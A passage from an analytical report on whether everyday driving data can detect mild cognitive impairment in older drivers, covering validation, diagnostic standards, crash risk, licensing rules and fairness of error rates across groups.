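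The combined model flagged 8 of the 10 drivers with MCI and 14 of the 41 without, for a positive predictive value of 36%. Its negative predictive value, the share of cleared drivers who were unimpaired, was 93%, only 13 percentage points above the share of unimpaired drivers in the whole group (80%).

Driving data helped a little more on the Nebraska benchmark that Hasan and colleagues use. Demographics alone gave an accuracy of 61.9%, and adding driving data raised it to 66.9%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 118 cases, 72 of them impaired, which would make the gain six more correct classifications. Labelling every case as impaired would have been 61% accurate, and driving data alone was less accurate than that.

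### Testing on another cohort

Testing a model on held-out drivers shows whether it works on new people from the same study. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers apply the model, without retraining it, to people from a different study or place. Neither the models in the studies described here nor the DRIVES model of MCI has a published external validation. Medical Dialogues' *Driving Pattern Changes Help Detect Early Cognitive Decline* notes that the DRIVES participants were mostly white and highly educated.

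The cohorts' devices and definitions differ so much that a model trained on hard-braking counts from LongROAD would give meaningless results on the Florida data. Before testing a model from one cohort on another, researchers would have to agree on measures that different devices can record in the same way, such as trips, destinations and distance from home.

LongROAD recruited drivers at five sites (Ann Arbor, Baltimore, Cooperstown, Denver and San Diego), so its researchers could train a model on four sites and test it on the fifth. This would be a partial test of how well the model works elsewhere, because the roads, weather and people would change but the equipment would stay the same. With 64 cases, each site would have about 13 on average, so the result for any one site would be imprecise.

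### A sound test

Most of the faults above have known remedies. A convincing test would go roughly like this:

1. Divide the drivers into training and test groups before doing anything else, so that all of a person's months or trips stay together.
2. Choose variables, create synthetic cases and set the cut-off using only the training group. Moshfeghi's team did this with SMOTE, which they applied afresh each time they left out a driver.
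3. If there are several models to compare, choose between them within the training group too, and run only the winner on the test group.
4. Give each test driver one score, however many trips they made.
5. Keep the real proportion of impaired people in the test group, or work out the positive predictive value for the population that would use the model.
6. Report the result beside those of a constant guess and a model with only age, sex and education.
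7. For a claim of early warning, use only driving from before the diagnosis.
8. Run the finished model on another cohort.

The test also needs enough impaired people. A standard formula gives the following margins of error for a model with a true AUC of about 0.75.

| Impaired drivers | Unimpaired drivers | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | ±0.19 |
| 64 | 2,913 | ±0.07 |
| 100 | 500 | ±0.06 |

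The top row is the size of the Florida study, which was too small to reliably distinguish a fairly good model from a nearly useless one. The earlier Florida study of 36 drivers had the same problem. The middle row corresponds to LongROAD, whose team could therefore get a reasonably precise answer by splitting the data behind the 88% figure by driver and giving each person one score.

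## Diagnosis, fitness to drive and crash risk

A model that reliably recognises impairment in drivers outside its training data still only sorts people into groups. The fourth premise also requires that the result help someone make a better decision. A doctor might use a score to offer a memory assessment, and a licensing authority might use it to call someone in for a road test. These uses need different evidence, because a diagnosis of MCI gives fairly little information about how dangerous a driver is.

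### Steps in validating a digital measure

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) sets out a common three-step framework for health sensors and treats clinical utility as a further question.

| Step | Question | Position of driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor give correct readings? | Good for location; less certain for braking, where a slight tilt of the device can change the count |
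| Analytical validation | Does the algorithm turn those readings into the measure it claims to produce? | Good for some measures, such as left turns; poor for hard braking |
| Clinical validation | Does the measure track a clinical state in a defined group of people? | The subject of most published studies, usually with few impaired drivers |
| Clinical utility | Does using the measure improve health or inform a decision? | Almost untested |

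Engineers can verify an accelerometer by putting it on a shaking table whose acceleration they know. Analytical validation of a hard braking count would compare the events the algorithm detects with independent measurements of braking in real cars.

Many driving studies have moved on to clinical validation before they finished checking that their devices measure driving accurately, which makes null results hard to interpret. If a study finds no difference in hard braking between impaired and unimpaired drivers, impairment may have no effect on braking, or the device may be recording potholes as hard braking.

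Goldsack and colleagues also tie clinical validation to a particular use and population. A measure that works in St. Louis volunteers, most of them white and highly educated, still needs validation in other groups. The four American cohorts only observe drivers. To establish utility, researchers would have to give scores to some drivers or their doctors, withhold them from others and compare outcomes.

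### What counts as a true case

Clinical validation depends on the reference standard, the method researchers use to decide who is impaired. Goldsack and colleagues keep "gold standard" in quotation marks because the term often means only the best measurement people currently agree on.

Tappen and colleagues at Florida Atlantic use one of the more thorough diagnostic methods. They test attention, memory, language, planning and visuospatial skill, interview the driver and someone who knows the driver well, and refer conflicting results to a panel of four experts. They diagnose MCI in people who report memory problems, have an abnormal CDR and score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on at least one test. They diagnose pre-MCI in people who have a normal CDR but at least one abnormal test result.

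But the more tests people take, the more likely they are to do badly on one by chance. About 6.7% of healthy people score 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on any given test. With ten independent scores, the share who do so at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^{10} \approx 0.50$$

Real test scores overlap, so the true share is lower. Even so, 10 of the 13 "impaired" drivers in the January 2026 study were classified as pre-MCI, and some of those 10 may have had no impairment.

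Di and colleagues used medical records and interviews to identify cases in LongROAD, so they found only those that someone had already noticed. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) estimates that primary care clinicians miss between 29% and 76% of patients with dementia. They probably miss a larger share of people with MCI, whose symptoms are milder.

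Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers are impaired, but only 40 have a diagnosis on record. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 80 impaired drivers and 180 unimpaired ones, so 31% of its flags are correct. If researchers check the flags against the records, only 32 of the 260, or 12%, appear correct, because the other 48 impaired drivers flagged have no recorded diagnosis.

Records can also make a model look better than it is. People whose impairment is already on record tend to be more severely affected, and they may see doctors more often for other reasons. A model could score well by detecting frequent trips to a clinic rather than the impairment itself.

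Other studies use narrower standards. Lynch and colleagues measured cognition with the MoCA alone. *Exploring driving behaviors as biomarkers for early identification of individuals at risk* (Danda, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 people with amyloid and 35 without, all with normal cognition. This comparison tests whether driving is linked to brain disease, so a positive result would not show that driving data can detect impairment.

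A full neuropsychological diagnosis is better than a search of medical records, but it can change. The USPSTF cites studies in which 10 to 40% of people with mild cognitive impairment returned to normal over about four to five years. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting people as impaired only if two assessments in a row find impairment.

### What driving adds to a short cognitive test

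A driving score should be compared with tests that take a few minutes and need no equipment in the car. *Population screening for dementia in adults* (2025), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), summarises the accuracy of several, including the AD8, eight questions that a relative or friend can answer about changes in someone's memory and daily life. The figures for the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), an older 30-point test, come from USPSTF.

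| Test | Time needed | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD8 | Under 3 minutes | MCI or dementia | AUC 0.83 |
| MoCA | About 10 minutes | MCI | Sensitivity 81 to 97%, specificity 60 to 86% |
| MMSE | 5 to 10 minutes | Dementia | Sensitivity 89%, specificity 90% |
| Four driving measures in DRIVES | Up to 40 months | MCI | AUC 0.82 |

So the AD8, a three-minute questionnaire, does about as well as 40 months of driving records. The comparison is rough because the AD8 figure includes people with dementia, who are easier to identify, and some of the AD8 studies took place in clinics and hospitals. Also, nobody has published a test of the driving model on another cohort.

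The Florida study is another reason to doubt that driving data add much. Tappen and colleagues found that MoCA scores differed significantly between their impaired and unimpaired drivers, but none of the eight driving measures was significant in their final model. They used the MoCA only to decide who could enter the study, so the diagnosis did not depend on it.

DRIVES comes closest to measuring what driving data add to other information. A more useful test for doctors would compare a model based on the MoCA, age and education with one that also includes driving data, using drivers whose data were not used to build either model.

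Screening with driving records could reach people who would never book a memory test. It also avoids the practice effect, in which people can get better at a cognitive test by taking it again. However, anyone flagged by their driving score still has to attend an assessment before a doctor can diagnose anything.

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease look for proteins associated with the disease, but a positive result does not show how well someone drives. Driving data are unlikely to match blood tests at detecting preclinical disease, since five driving variables reached an AUC of only 0.73 in the earlier DRIVES analysis. They might instead help show when the disease starts to affect everyday life. Tappen and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how changes in driving relate to the newer blood markers.

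### Whether earlier detection helps patients

The best direct evidence on screening is IU-CHOICE, an American trial that randomly assigned 4,005 people to cognitive screening or a control group. According to the USPSTF, researchers found no difference between the groups in quality of life at 1, 6 or 12 months, or in health care use or planning for future care at 12 months. Screening did not increase depression or anxiety either.

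This trial is weak evidence that early detection has no benefit, because 66% of the people who screened positive refused further assessment. If 10% of the screened group had positive results, about 3.4% of the group would have gone on to an assessment, and even a 10-point gain in quality of life for each of them would have raised the group's average by only about 0.3 points. The trial was also missing 42% of its quality-of-life data at 12 months.

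It is stronger evidence that a flag alone may achieve very little. A driving score could easily have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree if people fear losing their licence.

Treatment for MCI is limited too. USPSTF found four trials of older dementia drugs in people with MCI, with 1,919 participants in total, and the drugs did not improve overall cognition in any of them. Newer drugs, such as lecanemab and donanemab, remove amyloid from the brain. The UK committee's evidence review concludes that new drugs have yet to show meaningful benefits in preclinical or early disease, especially once safety and cost are considered.

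Grover and Burt (2026), in *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis*, describe a study in which older Americans who had a yearly Medicare check-up tended to have MCI identified sooner. This finding does not show whether those people fared any better.

The most plausible benefit of an early driving flag is time to plan. Apolinario and colleagues describe a study in which only 9.3% of people with dementia had made plans to stop driving, although 46.5% had completed an advance directive. About 61% of their relatives or other contacts said the decision to stop had been abrupt. DRIVES researcher Ganesh Babulal, quoted by WashU Medicine, favours starting the conversation early and points to rehabilitation programmes, often led by occupational therapists, that help older drivers adapt to physical and cognitive changes. These programmes can help whether the cause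 of the changes is Alzheimer's disease or a stiff neck, so they do not depend on a correct diagnosis.

### The position of screening bodies

On 27 November 2025, the UK National Screening Committee again considered population screening for dementia and recommended against it. According to the draft minutes (UK NSC, 2026), the committee saw no accurate and reliable test, and worried that with so little treatment available, screening would do more harm than good. UK NSC's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025) reports that the Alzheimer's Society, Alzheimer's Research UK and Dementia UK supported the recommendation, but wanted the committee to check for new evidence every year instead of every three years.

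The American position is more neutral. In 2020 the USPSTF found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening people aged 65 and over who have no recognised symptoms. It is updating this statement and posted its *Final Research Plan* (2025) in June. Its draft plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), lists safety among the outcomes that screening might improve, so evidence on driving could become relevant.

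Neither position discourages doctors from investigating symptoms. If a daughter notices that her father keeps getting lost on the way to her house, assessing him is ordinary medical care. If software scores every older driver in the country and contacts those with high scores, that is screening, and the software would have to meet the same standards as a screening questionnaire. A driving score that a doctor orders for someone with memory complaints would have to meet a lower standard, and impairment is much more common among such patients.

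### Two drivers

Suppose a woman with MCI drives five miles to the shops and back three times a week, always by day. A man of the same age with normal cognition drives 12,000 miles a year, much of it on motorways at night, and regularly speeds.

| | Woman with MCI | Unimpaired man |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 1,560 | 12,000 |
| Crashes per million miles (invented) | 10 | 8 |
| Expected crashes a year | 0.016 | 0.096 |

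The woman is slightly more likely to crash on any given mile, but the man should have about six times as many crashes a year. His are also likely to be worse, because he drives faster.

A good diagnostic model should flag the woman and clear the man. Her short trips, small driving space and lack of speeding resemble the pattern associated with impairment in DRIVES. A model of crash risk should probably rank the man as the higher risk. Speeding can be evidence of both good health and danger. In the 2020 comparison by Davis and colleagues, it was less common in preclinical disease but was associated with more collisions and near misses.

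The woman may still be unsafe. She might fail to notice a child at a crossing, even on a short route in daylight. Someone would have to watch her drive to find out.

### Crashes and road tests in MCI and dementia

Huisingh, Owsley and colleagues (2018), in *General Cognitive Impairment as a Risk Factor for Motor Vehicle Collision Involvement*, followed 2,000 Alabama drivers aged 70 and over for up to three years. The sample is better than most because the team drew it at random from a list of licensed drivers instead of recruiting from clinics. They counted crashes from police records.

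At the start of the study, 46 drivers (2.3%) scored below 24 on the MMSE, a common cut-off for possible dementia. Their crash rate per mile was 2.33 times that of the other drivers, and their rate of crashes that police judged to be their fault was 3.45 times as high. After adjustment for age, vision, visual processing speed and other factors, the ratio for all crashes fell to 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.44).

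The adjusted figure indicates whether the MMSE predicts crashes once a doctor already knows the person's age and processing speed. It does not show that cognitive impairment is harmless, because dementia reduces processing speed and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. With 46 impaired drivers, the interval is also too wide to rule out a doubling of risk.

Even if the crude ratio is right, drivers with low scores account for few crashes. If they drove as far as everyone else, their share would be

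$$\frac{0.023 \times 2.33}{0.023 \times 2.33 + 0.977} \approx 5\%$$

or about 15 of the 278 crashes in the study. The other 95% involved drivers who scored 24 or more.

A change in score was somewhat more informative. Drivers whose estimated MMSE score fell by at least a point in the first year had 1.64 times the rate of at-fault crashes afterwards (1.04 to 2.57). But Huisingh and colleagues used the MMSE only at the start and a different test by telephone a year later, which they converted with the formula

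$$\text{MMSE} = 32 - 0.75 \times \text{telephone error score}$$

A perfect telephone score converts to 32, although the MMSE stops at 30. When the team analysed change as a continuous measure instead of splitting drivers at a single cutoff, they found no association with crashes. Decline could plausibly predict crashes better than a single score does, but testing this requires a study that gives drivers the same test twice.

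Studies of people with diagnosed dementia give higher but less consistent estimates. In the three caregiver-report studies that Apolinario and colleagues reviewed, drivers with dementia had 2.5 to 8 times the crash risk of other drivers. State records mostly showed no such increase, perhaps because caregivers notice minor collisions that nobody reports to the police, or remember a relative's crashes better once they are worried.

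People who have stopped driving also complicate these estimates. In a Honolulu study from the same review, 78% of men with normal cognition still drove, compared with 46% of those with a CDR of 0.5, 22% of those with a CDR of 1 and one of the 23 with a CDR of 2. Crash studies therefore include only those drivers with dementia who, with their families and doctors, have decided that they can still manage. Their crash rate is probably lower than it would be if everyone with dementia kept driving.

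Many people with milder impairment keep driving. Michigan Medicine's *Majority of older adults with cognitive impairment still drive* describes a survey in South Texas in which 61.4% of people with scores suggesting cognitive impairment were current drivers. About a third of caregivers were concerned about the person's driving. Lewis Morgenstern, the study's senior author, says driving is probably appropriate for some people with MCI but may not be for others.

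Road tests support that view. Apolinario's team also review a study of 46 people with MCI and 59 without, in which those with MCI had about four times the odds of a less than optimal overall rating. But the average differences were small, and the drivers with MCI did not reach the level of significant impairment. Tappen and colleagues cite a study of American veterans referred for a driving evaluation, in which 18% failed and failure was unrelated to diagnosis.

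A review of 19 studies found that drivers with dementia performed clearly worse than healthy drivers. Their most common errors were poor lane control, driving too slowly and taking too long to turn left. But a diagnosis is an imprecise basis for deciding who should stop driving. An American neurology guideline recommended that everyone with a Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) of 1 give up driving. In the Australian memory-clinic study, 42% of the drivers who would have had to stop under that recommendation passed the road test.

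### Hard braking as a stand-in for crashes

Crashes are rare, so researchers often count hard braking instead. In Alabama, police recorded about 46 crashes a year per 1,000 drivers. Drivers in LongROAD average about 46 hard braking events each per year, roughly 1,000 times the Alabama crash rate.

The larger number of hard-braking events helps only if drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often. Google's work on hard braking concerns dangerous roads, and finding more crashes on roads with more hard braking does not establish that drivers who brake hard more often crash more.

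The available comparisons between drivers give little support for using hard braking as an indicator of driving errors or crashes. In Rhode Island, hard braking did not reliably match errors seen on video, and the Dutch electric cars had fewer harsh events but more at-fault claims. In LongROAD, drivers with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder had only 7% more hard braking events than other drivers but 74% more self-reported crashes.

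Records of hard braking can also miss dangerous errors. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake produces no hard braking event until the car hits something, and perhaps not even then.

Researchers could use LongROAD to test directly whether a driver's hard braking in one year predicts crashes in the next, after allowing for mileage and road type. Its 2,977 drivers had an average of about 30 months of records, so at the Alabama crash rate they would have had roughly 340 police-reported crashes. Until someone shows that hard braking predicts crashes in older drivers, a rise in hard braking is better described as a change in driving than as a rise in crash risk.

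### Agreement between everyday driving and road tests

Records of everyday driving and road tests have given conflicting results in at least two groups. The patients with mild Alzheimer's disease in the video study by Davis and colleagues had all passed a road test, but they made far more errors than healthy drivers in everyday driving. People with preclinical Alzheimer's disease do worse on road tests, but the small 2019 DRIVES study found that they drove less aggressively day to day.

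These results do not necessarily contradict each other. Everyday driving data reflect a driver's choice of roads as well as skill, so a weak driver who keeps to quiet roads may look better in daily life than on the test.

Measurement error also limits how closely they could agree. If the road test had a reliability of 0.7 and the driving measure 0.8, even two measures of exactly the same ability would correlate at only

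$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.75$$

A useful study would give drivers a road test, record their everyday driving for the next few months and compare the test scores with the recordings, which the examiner would not see. Candrive would also be a good source for research on how everyday driving relates to safety. It is a Canadian cohort of 928 drivers aged 70 and over, with recorders in their cars, yearly assessments and official crash records.

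### The low-mileage bias

Crash rates per mile rise in old age, but part of the increase may be because many older people drive little. At any age, people who drive few miles tend to have more crashes per mile. Researchers call this distortion the low-mileage bias.

Road type is one reason crash rates per mile can differ between equally skilled drivers. Suppose every driver has 8 crashes per million miles on local streets and 2 on motorways. Someone who drives 2,000 miles a year, all on local streets, has a rate of 8 per million. Someone who drives 3,000 local miles and 9,000 motorway miles a year has a rate of 3.5 per million.

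Now suppose that 10% of 50-year-olds and 80% of 80-year-olds follow the low-mileage pattern, and the rest follow the other.

| | Miles per driver a year | Crashes per 1,000 drivers a year | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 11,000 | 39 | 3.6 |
| Age 80 | 4,000 | 21 | 5.3 |

The 80-year-olds have 48% more crashes per mile, but 46% fewer per person. Neither difference has anything to do with how well they drive.

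In 2006, Jim Langford and colleagues used a large Dutch survey to compare drivers of different ages who drove similar distances. Most drivers aged 75 and over were at least as safe as younger drivers with the same mileage. Only those who drove less than 3,000 km a year, just over a tenth of the older group, showed signs of a higher crash rate.

The main objection is that drivers reported their own mileage. Loren Staplin and colleagues argued in 2008 that low-mileage drivers tend to underestimate their distance and high-mileage drivers to overestimate it. If two people each drive 6,000 miles and have the same number of crashes, but one reports 3,000 miles and the other 12,000, the first appears to have four times the crash rate per mile. Errors like this could create a low-mileage effect where none exists.

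Dataloggers largely solve that problem. In 2017, Jonathan Antin and colleagues used recorded mileage from a large American naturalistic study and still found support for the bias. The bias is therefore probably real, although its size in self-reported data is less certain.

A second objection, which better mileage data do not answer, is that people may drive little because they are already ill or losing confidence. The frailty results from LongROAD fit this explanation. If decline both reduces mileage and makes each mile more dangerous, comparing only people with equal mileage will hide some of the harm that decline causes. The comparison would still help to test whether old age itself makes drivers dangerous, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a particular low-mileage driver is safe.

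LongROAD has too few low-mileage drivers to settle the matter easily. At the average Alabama crash rate, the 179 people in the frailty study who drove under 3,000 miles a year would have about eight police-reported crashes a year in total.

The denominator of a driving score can affect who looks dangerous. The woman with MCI would rank as more dangerous than the man who speeds if the score used crashes per mile, but far less dangerous if it used crashes per year. A licensing authority that wants to reduce the number of crashes should care about the yearly figure, while a family deciding whether to accept a lift should care more about the risk on that trip.

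### How licensing authorities test older drivers

Japan has one of the more demanding systems, in which drivers aged 75 and over take a cognitive test when they renew their licence, and those with certain recent traffic violations must also pass a skills test. According to The Straits Times' *Japan to toughen skills test for elderly drivers in bid to curb accidents* (2026), the police introduced the skills test in May 2022 but later found it did not properly identify high-risk drivers. CNA's *Japan to make driving tests harder for some older motorists* (2026) reports that drivers over 75 caused about 18% of the country's fatal accidents the previous year.

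In September 2026 an expert panel recommended a stricter version of the test, which the police aim to introduce in 2027. The present test has five manoeuvres, including a complete stop and turns in both directions. The new one would add a change of direction, in which the driver reverses while steering, stops, turns the wheel the other way and moves forward. The added manoeuvre is meant to check pedal control, because drivers suspected of pressing the accelerator instead of the brake have continued to cause accidents.

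The scoring would also change. The penalty for crossing a stop line at a junction would double from 20 points to 40. The pass mark is 70, so if marks start from 100, a single such error would be enough to fail a driver, which it isn't now. Drivers who stop without checking for traffic in both directions would lose 10 points instead of none.

The new manoeuvre is a sensible test of pedal control, but even people who eventually press the wrong pedal rarely do so, so most of them would probably pass. The stricter scoring will fail more drivers. Judging whether it fails the right ones requires comparing the later crash rates of those who pass and those who fail, which is difficult if the people who fail stop driving.

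Other places rely more on reports. Apolinario and colleagues describe countries where doctors, police officers and relatives can refer a driver, who must then take a standard assessment to keep the licence. In Britain, drivers renew their licence at 70 and every three years after that, and declare any relevant medical conditions themselves. This is cheap, but it works badly for people who can no longer judge their own driving because of dementia.

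There is no clear example of a licensing authority that accepts datalogger records from an older person's own car as evidence of fitness to drive. The nearest precedent is the alcohol interlock, a breath-testing device that some authorities require in the cars of convicted drink-drivers. Its log can affect whether they get a full licence back. But an interlock compares a breath sample with a set limit, and there is not enough evidence at present to set an equivalent limit for hard braking or driving space.

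A score from driving data could more realistically be used as a reason to offer a road test, much as traffic violations are in Japan. It might identify people whom the police have never stopped. To justify even this use, researchers would need to show that drivers selected by the score fail the test more often than randomly chosen drivers of the same age, and preferably more often than drivers a doctor would have referred anyway.

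## Unequal errors between groups of older drivers

Any score used to select drivers for a road test or a memory assessment will misclassify some of them. The fifth premise requires that these errors do not fall unfairly on some groups of drivers. A score can look accurate overall and still produce far more false alarms in one neighbourhood than in another.

### Three definitions of a fair score

Research on fair algorithms relies heavily on three statistical definitions:

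- **Equal false positive rates:** the score wrongly flags the same share of unimpaired people in every group.
- **Equal sensitivity:** it catches the same share of impaired people in every group.
- **Equal meaning:** a given result implies the same chance of impairment in every group. For a risk score this is called calibration, and for a flag it means equal positive predictive value (PPV).

Suppose a score treats short trips as a sign of decline. Drivers in group A live far from shops, while those in group B live nearby and make short trips whether or not they are impaired. Each group has 1,000 drivers, 15% of them impaired. Sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, but specificity is 0.90 in A and 0.70 in B.

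| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired drivers flagged | 120 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Unimpaired drivers flagged | 85 of 850 | 255 of 850 |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 32% |

The score has equal sensitivity in both groups but does not meet the other two definitions. An unimpaired driver in group B is three times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A, and a doctor should put much less trust in a flag on a driver in group B. Pooling the groups would give a specificity of 80% and a PPV of 41%, which would hide these differences.

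Impairment is equally common in A and B, so this gap is not mathematically inevitable. A score that adjusted for the distance to the shops might satisfy all three definitions.

The definitions conflict when prevalence differs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, which holds for any classifier:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

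Here FPR is the false positive rate and $p$ is prevalence. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes that all three measures can be equal across groups only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

Among older drivers, the conflict is hardest to avoid between age groups. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 35% of Americans aged 85 and over have dementia, about three times the estimate for everyone aged 65 and over. Suppose 10% of drivers in their late sixties and 30% of those in their eighties are impaired, and a score has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both groups. Then 47% of flagged drivers in the younger group would be impaired, compared with 77% in the older group. For that figure to be 60% in both groups at the same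 sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be 6% in the younger group and 23% in the older.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly avoids this conflict by requiring calibration only of the risk scores and equal error rates only of the decisions based on them. But if error rates are equal and functional decline is more common in one group, a flagged driver in that group is still more likely to have it than a flagged driver in the other.

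Another option is to use a different cut-off for each group. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, half of one group and 30% of the other had the condition. Lowering the second group's cut-off to a risk of 30% brought both false positive rates to about 27%. However, someone with a risk just above 30% is then flagged in one group but not in the other.

Philosophers disagree about which of these gaps are unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that a group with more people just above the cut-off will have more false positives, even if the score treats everyone at the same risk alike. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful at first sight, so a statistical gap alone would not be unfair. Group B has a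 good complaint on either view, because the score penalises its members for living near shops and a flag is less reliable for them.

The best definition of fairness depends partly on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal sensitivity may matter most for a screening test that only prompts further review, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that doctors compare with a single cut-off. By the same reasoning, equal sensitivity is suitable when a flag leads to the offer of a memory assessment, but equal false positive rates matter more if the person could lose their licence.

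### Who took part in the studies

The main cohorts were mostly white or did not report race, and their members had spent a long time in education.

| Cohort | Race or ethnicity | Education | Some limits on who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVES | Mostly white | Highly educated | No adapted vehicles |
| LongROAD | 86.0% white, 7.3% Black, 2.8% Hispanic, 2.4% Asian | 64.1% with at least a bachelor's degree | Aged 65 to 79; fluent in English |
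| Nebraska (118 drivers) | Collected but not in the published results | 15.9 years on average | Able to communicate in English; no confounding medical conditions |
| Florida Atlantic (36 drivers) | Not reported | About 16 years on average | Passed tests of vision, hearing, strength and flexibility |

LongROAD's members were also fairly well off, with 32% reporting a household income of at least $100,000. The sites sent 40,806 recruitment letters, and only 7.3% of recipients joined.

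Earlier research on driving has the same weakness. *Driving Outcomes among Older Adults* (Babulal, Williams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies that included race or ethnicity. In 14 of them, minority groups made up less than 20% of the sample. Only four of the 18 were designed to examine racial differences.

Di and colleagues' LongROAD paper, Tappen and colleagues' 2026 Florida paper and the Nebraska paper *Identifying and Predicting Cognitive Decline Using Multi-Modal Sensor Data* do not report accuracy by race, sex, income or neighbourhood. Neither does the abstract of the *Neurology* study, reprinted by Neuroscience News. The closest evidence comes from Moshfeghi and colleagues, whose model did worse when tested without gender. That suggests the model relied on gender but does not show whether it made more mistakes about men or women.

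LongROAD had 218 Black drivers, and at the cohort's overall rate about five of them would have developed MCI or dementia. A sensitivity estimate from five people would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Specificity depends on the unimpaired drivers, and with about 213 of them the margin would be only about 5 points. The LongROAD team could therefore check now whether their model gives Black drivers false alarms more often, but they could not reliably tell whether it misses a larger share of those who are impaired.

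Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others. A score might have similar error rates for men and women, and for city and rural drivers, but a higher one for rural women.

### Differences in driving without decline

The best evidence for a real counterpart to group B comes from LongROAD. Shi, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Home neighborhood, Driving Exposure and Safety among Older Adults*, used two years of records from 1,200 drivers in San Diego and Cooperstown. They adjusted for factors including age, sex, race, education, income, physical health and cognition. Compared with rural drivers, city drivers made trips 2.6 miles shorter, took 11 percentage points more of their trips within 15 miles of home, and had 72% more rapid decelerations per mile.

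These gaps are large compared with those linked to impairment. In the Nebraska study, impaired drivers took 94.3% of their trips within 15 miles of home, and healthy drivers took 93.1%. Shi's average turn ratios imply that left turns made up about 51.7% of city drivers' turns and 53.3% of rural drivers' turns. That gap is about as large as the modelled difference between normal cognition and Alzheimer's disease in Hardt's study.

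A model that combined several measures might make fewer mistakes about city drivers, because not all of their habits resemble decline. They drove above 80 mph 2.75 times as often per mile as rural drivers, whereas drivers with MCI in DRIVES tended to speed less. Most of the rural drivers probably came from Cooperstown, so some of the difference between city and rural drivers may reflect differences between southern California and upstate New York.

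Among 177 drivers with normal cognition in DRIVES, the 34 Black drivers reduced their monthly trips and mileage faster than the 143 white drivers. The difference remained after adjusting for biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, age, education and sex, and the two groups had done about equally well on a road test at the start. A score that treats a falling trip count as a sign of MCI would therefore probably give Black drivers more false alarms. But the group of Black drivers was small, and some of them may have had early cognitive changes that the assessment missed.

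A larger study in the 2018 review found the opposite pattern for change over time. Its 726 Black participants moved within a smaller area than its white participants at the start, but the white participants' area shrank more over the next five years. Which group gets more false alarms may therefore depend on whether a score uses a person's current driving space or the change in it.

*Driving Habits of Older Adults in Massachusetts* (Li, ProcterGray and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 370 people aged 65 and over, 307 of whom still drove. Men and women drove on about the same number of days, but men covered more miles. People with higher incomes were more likely to have driven in the past year. Drivers who were not white were more likely to avoid difficult conditions and trips out of town, even after the team adjusted for age, sex, income and housing density. The data are self-reported,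 and the survey could not show why drivers avoided these conditions and trips.

Sensitivity could differ between groups too. Wheeler, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *Race and Determinants of Health Moderate Associations Between Cognitive Decline and Driving*, studied 581 people from the control group of a cognitive training trial, about a quarter of them Black. In the full analysis, slowing mental speed was associated with more driving difficulty only among people whose neighbourhood and social circumstances were average or worse. If recorded driving follows the same pattern, a score could miss decline in people from better-off areas. However, participants reported their own driving difficulty, and dataloggers might pick up changes they did not notice.

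There is very little evidence on drivers with disabilities. DRIVES excluded adapted vehicles, and the Florida study excluded people who failed its strength and flexibility tests. Neither cohort shows how a model would score someone who brakes with a hand control.

### Bias in the diagnoses

All these error rates assume that the diagnoses are correct. Hasan and colleagues attribute underdiagnosis of MCI and dementia partly to the time and cost of assessment. Those obstacles are probably worse for people with less money or no clinic nearby, but none of the main driving studies has measured whether its diagnoses miss more cases in some groups than in others.

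Uneven diagnosis can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose two groups of 1,000 drivers each include 150 impaired people, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both. It flags 205 people in each group, 120 of them correctly. Now suppose doctors have diagnosed 60% of the impaired people in one group and 30% in the other. If researchers check the flags against medical records, as they would in LongROAD, 72 flags appear correct in the first group and only 36 in the second. The apparent PPVs are 35% and 18%, although the true figure is 59% in both.

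Training a model on these records could make it unfair in reality. If group membership were one of the inputs, the model would learn that the second group has half the risk of the first, lower that group's scores, and miss more of its impaired drivers, whom doctors are already the most likely to overlook.

Thorough assessments reduce this problem but have their own biases. WashU Medicine notes that the CDR detects impairment severe enough to affect daily life, and that cognition can decline for years before the rating changes. Someone who manages the household accounts may therefore show a problem earlier than someone whose spouse has always managed them.

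Tappen's team compare test results with norms for the person's age and education, so an 85-year-old has to score worse than a 70-year-old to be classed as abnormal. They do not adjust the driving measures in this way. Their model could therefore flag someone for driving like a typical 85-year-old, even when clinicians consider that person's cognition normal for 85. Driving norms based on age and type of neighbourhood would make the comparison more even.

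Language may also matter. LongROAD required participants to be fluent in English because some of its tests existed only in English, so its results cannot show how well a model would work for older people who speak little English, or whether clinicians would diagnose them correctly.

### Race as an input

In Di and colleagues' LongROAD model, age was the most important input, followed by the share of driving close to home and then race or ethnicity. The ranking measures how much each input helped the model classify records, so it does not show that race affects cognition or driving.

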